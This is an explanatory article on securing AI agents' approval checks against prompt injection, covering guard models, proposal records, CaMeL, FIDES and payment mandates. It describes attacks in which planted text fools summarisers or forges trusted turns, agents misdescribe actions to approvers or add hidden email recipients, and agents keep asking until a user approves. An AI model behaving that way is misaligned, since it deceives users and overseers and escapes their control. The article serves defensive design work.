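Parloa's results with a checker are more encouraging. The company first passed the call to its guard model as a live series of messages, and the guard sometimes acted as the customer service agent instead of judging the conversation. Putting the instructions and the transcript into one message stopped this. According to Luque Pérez, it also cut false triggers of the content filter by 71% and delay by 46%, without changing the model.

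Parloa then labelled each turn as trusted or untrusted using XML, a format that marks the parts of a document with tags. The agent's replies and the event labels are trusted, while everything the caller says is untrusted. A program disables any characters in the caller's words that the guard could read as tags, so a caller can't forge a trusted turn. If a caller claims that a supervisor already verified them, the guard can look for a trusted event that confirms it. The guard was 11.6 percentage points better at detecting callers who pose as someone else with the labelled version than with JSON, another common format.

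On 1,803 test conversations, the finished guard caught 91.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of legitimate callers. These figures come from a company testing its own product on scenarios it wrote, and Luque Pérez doesn't give the counts behind the 71%. The guard looks for manipulation by callers, while other filters check the agent's replies. The results therefore show that layout can greatly affect how a model judges a conversation, but not how well such a model would judge a deletion command.

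Most of the guard's misses in its hardest category involved callers who claimed in ordinary words that some step had already happened. Disabling tags doesn't help with these claims because they contain no tags. The guard has to detect that the event is missing from the trusted record.

A coding agent would need different labels. Parloa can treat its agent's replies as trusted because the caller is the main outsider, but a coding assistant may repeat a stranger's claim from a file it has read. In the repository example, the proposal's label should therefore be "written by the assistant", which identifies the author without implying that the content is trusted.

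### When an attacker targets the rewriting model

A language model that rewrites, summarises or filters hostile text has to read it first, so an attacker can target that model instead of the checker. If the attack works, the checker receives a request or summary that shows little sign of it. A false claim that entered the history as a tool result can then appear in the application's own summary.

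If a checker accepts whatever a rewriting model produces from the history, adding the rewriter reduces risk only if it is harder to fool than the checker. Suppose planted text would fool the checker 10% of the time if the checker read it directly. A rewriter that the same text fools 5% of the time would halve the risk, while one that it fools 20% of the time would double it.

Chen tested attacks of this kind on models that summarise an agent's history. The attacker controlled only outside text, such as a tool result, and tried to make the summariser leave out a rule. A fixed attack didn't raise the average rate of rule-breaking, which was 28% with the attack and 30% without. But after Chen optimised the wording, the attack worked on every model, including one that had completely resisted the fixed version and now broke the rule 65% of the time.

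PISanitizer limits the damage because it can only delete words from the original text. Its model is supposed to be fooled, but the filter never uses what that model writes. The filter could remove something important, but it couldn't add a false approval. DataFilter writes a new version of the text, so it has no such guarantee.

The same principle applies to summaries and rewritten requests. The application can keep the user's messages word for word and summarise outside text separately, labelling the summary as outside text. When a model rewrites "proceed" as a fuller request, a simple program can check that every branch name in the new request also appears in the assistant's proposal. That would catch a rewrite that added branches, but not one that dropped the words "except `march-demo`". To avoid that risk, the application would have to record the proposal in fixed fields when the assistant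 makes it, so that no model has to reconstruct it later.

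## Tying an approval to a recorded proposal

A rewriting model has to work out afterwards what the assistant offered to do. The application can avoid this by recording the offer when the assistant makes it. Trusted software, meaning ordinary code that neither the assistant nor an outsider can alter, writes the exact action into the fixed fields of a proposal record and shows the record to the user. A user who replies "Proceed" approves that record, and the checker then compares the assistant's command with it.

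### What the record contains

In the repository example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Delete branches |
| Location | The team's shared server |
| Targets | `login-fix`, `march-demo`, `css-test`, each with the identifier of its latest saved version |
| Limits | These three branches, one execution |
| Source of each value | Operation: the user's request to tidy. Targets: the server's list of branches |
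| Session and record number | Session 12, record 7 |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after the user sees it |
| Hash | A fingerprint of all the fields above |

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built ASU, a system that works in much this way, and describe it in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). Kodathala's earlier system, aiAuthZ, could prove that a user had recently written "proceed" but not which list they were answering. In ASU, a program on a separate computer converts each tool call into a standard description of its effects. It uses that description both for the card the user sees and for the final comparison. The assistant can add an explanation, but this appears in a box marked as untrusted and is not used in the comparison.

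The description has to be in a standard form so that two ways of writing the same action give the same hash. ASU makes file paths absolute, lowercases email addresses and rejects any argument that the tool doesn't declare. For branches, the software would also have to replace a search pattern with the matching branch names. Otherwise the user would be approving a pattern that could match more branches by the time the command ran.

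The record also needs the identifier of the branch's latest version, as well as its name. If a colleague adds a week's work to `css-test` after the user approves its deletion, the name still matches but the deletion now destroys more. The software can detect the change by comparing identifiers. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) discusses a related gap, in which an approved file stays the same while other files that it refers to change. If the user had approved a clean-up script that read its list of branches from a second file, the record would need to cover both files.

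### Comparing the command with the record

As before, E is the set of effects of the assistant's command. The software can now read G, the effects the user agreed to, from the approved record. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Record.** The assistant submits the deletion as a tool call. The software works out its effects, writes the record and its hash, and stores it as "pending".
2. **Show.** The software displays the record to the user.
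3. **Approve.** If the user accepts, the software marks that record "approved".
4. **Compare.** When the assistant issues its command, the software works out E in the same standard form. It allows the command only if the record is approved, unexpired and from this session, the branches haven't changed since, and E = G.
5. **Use up.** The software marks the record "used" and runs the stored action, not the assistant's new version of it.

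If any check in step 4 fails, the software blocks the command or asks the user. Suppose the repository has 17 old branches:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Record approved, unexpired and unused | Yes | Yes |
| Operation and location match | Yes | Yes |
| Branches in the command | 3 | 17 |
| Same branches as in the record | Yes | No, 14 extra |
| Verdict | Allow | Block |

Nothing in the third party's file can change this verdict, but the software must still protect the records, for example with the authentication codes described earlier.

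Step 3 is easiest to get right with a button. If the user types "proceed", the software has to decide whether the word is an acceptance, and anyone else who can write in the chat can type it too. ASU asks the user to approve on their phone with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the device. In tests, the phone gave measurably no more protection than a trusted window on the assistant's own computer, but none of the simulated attackers had taken over that computer's display.

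### Changed plans, partial approvals and repeats

The assistant may change its plan after the user approves it. If it wants to delete a fourth branch, it needs a new record. If it finds that `css-test` is still in use and wants to delete only the other two, the strict rule E = G would block the deletion, while the looser rule E ⊆ G would allow it. The looser rule is reasonable for separate deletions, since deleting fewer branches does no extra harm. It would be dangerous for a plan that backs up a branch and then deletes it, because the assistant could skip the backup and still delete the branch. A designer can therefore apply the looser rule to lists of independent targets and require everything else to match exactly.

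If the user changes their mind and writes "wait, keep `march-demo`" before the command runs, the software could suspend every unused approval as soon as the message arrives. The assistant would then have to propose the remaining two deletions again. A partial approval such as "yes, but keep `march-demo`" needs the same treatment, unless the card has a tick box for each branch.

When two proposals are open, a user who types "proceed" might be answering a question about deleting branches or one about renaming the main branch. ASU's standard settings allow only one pending card per session. An application that allows more needs a separate button on each card, so that every approval carries a record number.

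Finally, someone may try to use an approval twice. If a colleague later creates a new branch called `css-test`, the old approval shouldn't cover it, so the software marks the record as used in the same step that allows the command.

Many existing tools don't offer these protections by default. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits for building or running agents. They could test eight approval mechanisms for whether an approval stayed tied to one action, and four let the action change after approval. One of the four, Pydantic AI, took the details of the action from a message history supplied by the calling application, so a forged history could change what ran. In five toolkits, an approval worked a second time if someone restored an earlier saved state. Developers can close several of these gaps themselves.

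### Giving the record to a language model

An exact comparison determines whether the user approved this action, but not whether the action fits the original request. A designer may want a language model to judge that as well, and the model can read the record instead of the assistant's own account of what it is doing.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models from nine companies. Each model judged 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. In one condition the model received the agent's description of the action, and in another it received a card built from the action itself.

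| | Agent's description | Card built from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless actions refused | 0% | 16% |

In one case, a user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a second recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the agent's description but refused the card. The wrong refusals were partly an artifact of the test, because its emails contained placeholder text instead of a real report. The models gave this as the reason for 88 of the 103 wrong refusals, and without those the wrong-refusal rate would have been about 2%. The test was small and its designers wrote the cases by hand, but the improvement appeared in every model.

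The same researchers ran a larger test on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. A program acted as the approver. When the agent lied about what it was doing, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the approver saw the agent's description and 3% if it saw the card. But if the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the card didn't help. Removing the explanation cut the attack success rate to 5%. The explanation hardly affected the 15 language models, but leaving it out of the checker's view is still a simple precaution.

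*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar card for agents that control a web browser. The software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit, and checks them again just before submission. Across 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program again stood in for the user, so neither experiment tested how well people read such cards.

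### How fixed fields limit an attacker

A model that reads a record receives much less of an outsider's text than one that reads the conversation. If a field has k allowed values, an attacker who fully controls it can choose among only k messages, so the field carries at most log₂ k bits. For several fields, the limit is the sum:

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ

Suppose the record allows eight operations (3 bits) and two locations (1 bit), and each of the repository's 40 branches is either on the list or not (40 bits). An attacker who controlled everything could convey at most 44 bits. A 1,000-character file, with 95 printable choices per character, can carry 1,000 × log₂ 95, or about 6,570 bits. The attacker also can't argue, because the designer chose the meaning of every possible value in advance.

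Even a few bits can do great harm if an attacker controls them. An attacker who could set a yes-or-no field called "user approved" would reverse the checker's verdict, so only the trusted software should write that field.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much useful work an agent can do from fixed fields. One model read the untrusted text and could pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which chose the actions. The researchers also limited the length of lists, since a long list of numbers could encode a message.

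| Agent | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, fixed fields | Attacks that succeeded, free text | Attacks that succeeded, fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did no harm where a few numbers or time slots were enough. It did more harm with bug reports, because the explanation in the report helps the agent find a repair. An approval to delete branches is more like the numbers and time slots, since a short list of values describes it completely.

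Names, file paths and addresses fit this scheme less well. Anyone who can create a branch can choose its name, and a name can contain words that a language model might take as a claim or an instruction. An exact comparison avoids this problem because the program checks only whether two names are identical. Before showing a name to a model, the software can replace it with a number, as Jacob and colleagues did with file paths in the bug-fixing test. People need to see the real names, so ASU puts them in quotation marks, makes invisible characters visible and shortens very long values.

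An accurate record can also describe a harmful plan. Suppose the assistant concluded from the third party's file that `login-fix` was obsolete, when `login-fix` held the only copy of a month's work. The user might approve the plan, and the command would match the record. The "source" field gives some protection, because it could show that the reason for including `login-fix` came from that file. To fill in the field, the software has to track how each value reached the assistant.

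### Keeping outsiders' text away from the plan

Several research groups have built assistants that do this tracking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind such designs: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to follow this principle. In the simplest, the model only picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. In another, called plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before reading anything from outside. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a third step, though it can still change what the email says.

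The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

- A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry it out.
- A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from outside text when the program calls for them.
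- An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
- Before each tool call, fixed rules check the labels and allow or deny the call.

For example, a program might look up Bob's address in a channel's messages and send him a meeting time. A planted message could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it couldn't make the program delete a file. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would stop the program from sending the meeting time to the wrong person.

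In the repository example, such a program could list the branches, select the old ones and delete them. The third party's file couldn't add a step, but the program doesn't define which branches count as old. If that judgement depended on text in the repository, an outsider could still influence which branches are deleted. The user would still need to approve the resulting list, so a proposal record complements CaMeL.

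The protection is strong but can leave many harmless tasks unfinished. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. That gap may not be typical, because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code and were comparing it with their own product. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since a strict separation can't handle tasks where the untrusted text determines the steps, such as "do everything on the list in this email", as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out.

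Information-flow control is a more flexible version of the same idea. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both is untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model behind variable names. The model can open a variable if it needs to, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and fixed rules bar it from most consequential actions. The labels can also record a value's type, so a rule could accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text.

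With its rules on, FIDES stopped every real attack in AgentDojo, while 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent. The table shows the share of harmless tasks that each completed with GPT-4o.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Better models reduce the cost. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

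Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents, because in practice an unprotected agent has to ask a person before every consequential action, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when its rules can't approve one. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, takes these rules into account when planning, which cut the number of human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but the user is then trusting everything in the email, including a line they may have overlooked. A proposal record that listed all ten actions would also need only one approval, and would show the user what they were agreeing to.

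Like the checkers described earlier, these systems can lose track of who wrote what when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent included text from a database in its instructions to a second agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database could therefore make the second agent send private data to an outsider. To fix this, they built multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with multi-CaMeL.

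CaMeLoT checks the privileged model's whole program before any tool runs. A team could require an approval step before any deletion on every path through the program. If a path lacks that step, CaMeLoT reports the path to the model, which can repair the program. It sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops.

All these systems protect assistants, but the same division could protect a checker. One model would read the untrusted text and fill in fixed fields, and another would decide the verdict. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor in which one role reads and another decides, but leaves that monitor out of the main comparison, so there is little evidence yet of how well the design works.

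### Single-use approvals and signed payments

OpenAI's Codex already has a narrow form of single-use approval. When Auto-review denies an action, the user can type `/approve`, pick the action from a list of up to ten recent denials and allow one retry. According to OpenAI, the approval covers that exact action in the same context, but not similar later actions. In the repository example, if the reviewer had wrongly denied version A, the user could approve that deletion without also permitting version B.

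The approval doesn't guarantee that the action will run. Codex adds a marker to the reviewer's input to show that the user has overridden the denial, but the reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Codex creates this record only after a denial, so the record doesn't help the reviewer interpret an ordinary "proceed".

European rules from 2018 require the code that authorises a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, applies a similar idea to AI agents that shop for people. The agent prepares two signed records, called mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and the user authorises them through a trusted screen. The specification requires deterministic software to validate the mandates, even if the company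 validating them uses an AI agent for other work.

The user doesn't have to be present for every purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes "open" mandates, which set limits in advance and name the one agent that may use them. When the agent later finds something to buy, it needs a "closed" mandate that contains a hash of the actual checkout and a link to the open one. A similar record for the repository might allow one assistant to delete up to ten branches this week, as long as the main branch already contains their changes.

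Kodathala and colleagues tried to get payments past the limits in AP2's mandates by disguising the amount, adding a decoy recipient or stretching a mandate to cover a different payee. AP2's validation code rejected all these attempts. But the sample screen showed a name that the merchant had chosen, while the mandate was tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the user. Spending limits also applied to the combined total of several purchases only if the developer kept track of that total.

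Signing can't correct a bad choice made earlier. As *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) explains, merchants write the product descriptions that the shopping agent reads before it fills the cart. A misleading description could steer the agent to a worse product, and every signature on the purchase would still be valid.

### When to ask the user

If the command doesn't match the record, the fallback is to ask the user, but people often approve such requests without reading them. In Anthropic's study, described earlier, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

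| Who stopped the command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Using both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The danger was also obvious from the commands themselves, which favors an automatic classifier. Auto mode missed more of the real cases where the danger came from a misread approval, and in those cases the user has information the classifier lacks.

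Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, which isn't alarming in itself because most of the commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject many of those because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger, but they evidently read the plans and form an opinion. A proposal record is more like a plan than like a prompt about a single command.

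The earlier calculation of when to ask assumed that people always answer correctly. Suppose instead that the user stops a bad action with probability r and always approves a good one. If p is the chance that the action is bad, the expected cost of asking is

C_ask + p(1 − r) × C_miss

If p is 2% and a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the average harm is 0.98 from blocking and 2 from allowing, counting a wrong block as 1. If r is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, the average harm from asking is 1.73 plus the harm of the interruption, so asking is worse than blocking. If a clearer question raised r to 90%, the average harm from asking would fall to 0.2 plus the interruption, and asking would be the best choice as long as the interruption was less than 0.78 times as bad as a wrong block.

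The number of questions matters as well as their wording. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that kept asking until someone said yes, and it succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even with limits on the number of requests. The result depends on assumptions about how often people make mistakes, but it gives designers a reason to let the software settle every case it can.

Asking the user is still worthwhile when only they know the answer and a mistake would be hard to undo. With the record, the software can ask about the difference between E and G instead of the whole command. For version B, it could write, "You approved deleting 3 branches. This command would delete 14 more." It would then list the 14 names, with "keep them" as the default answer.
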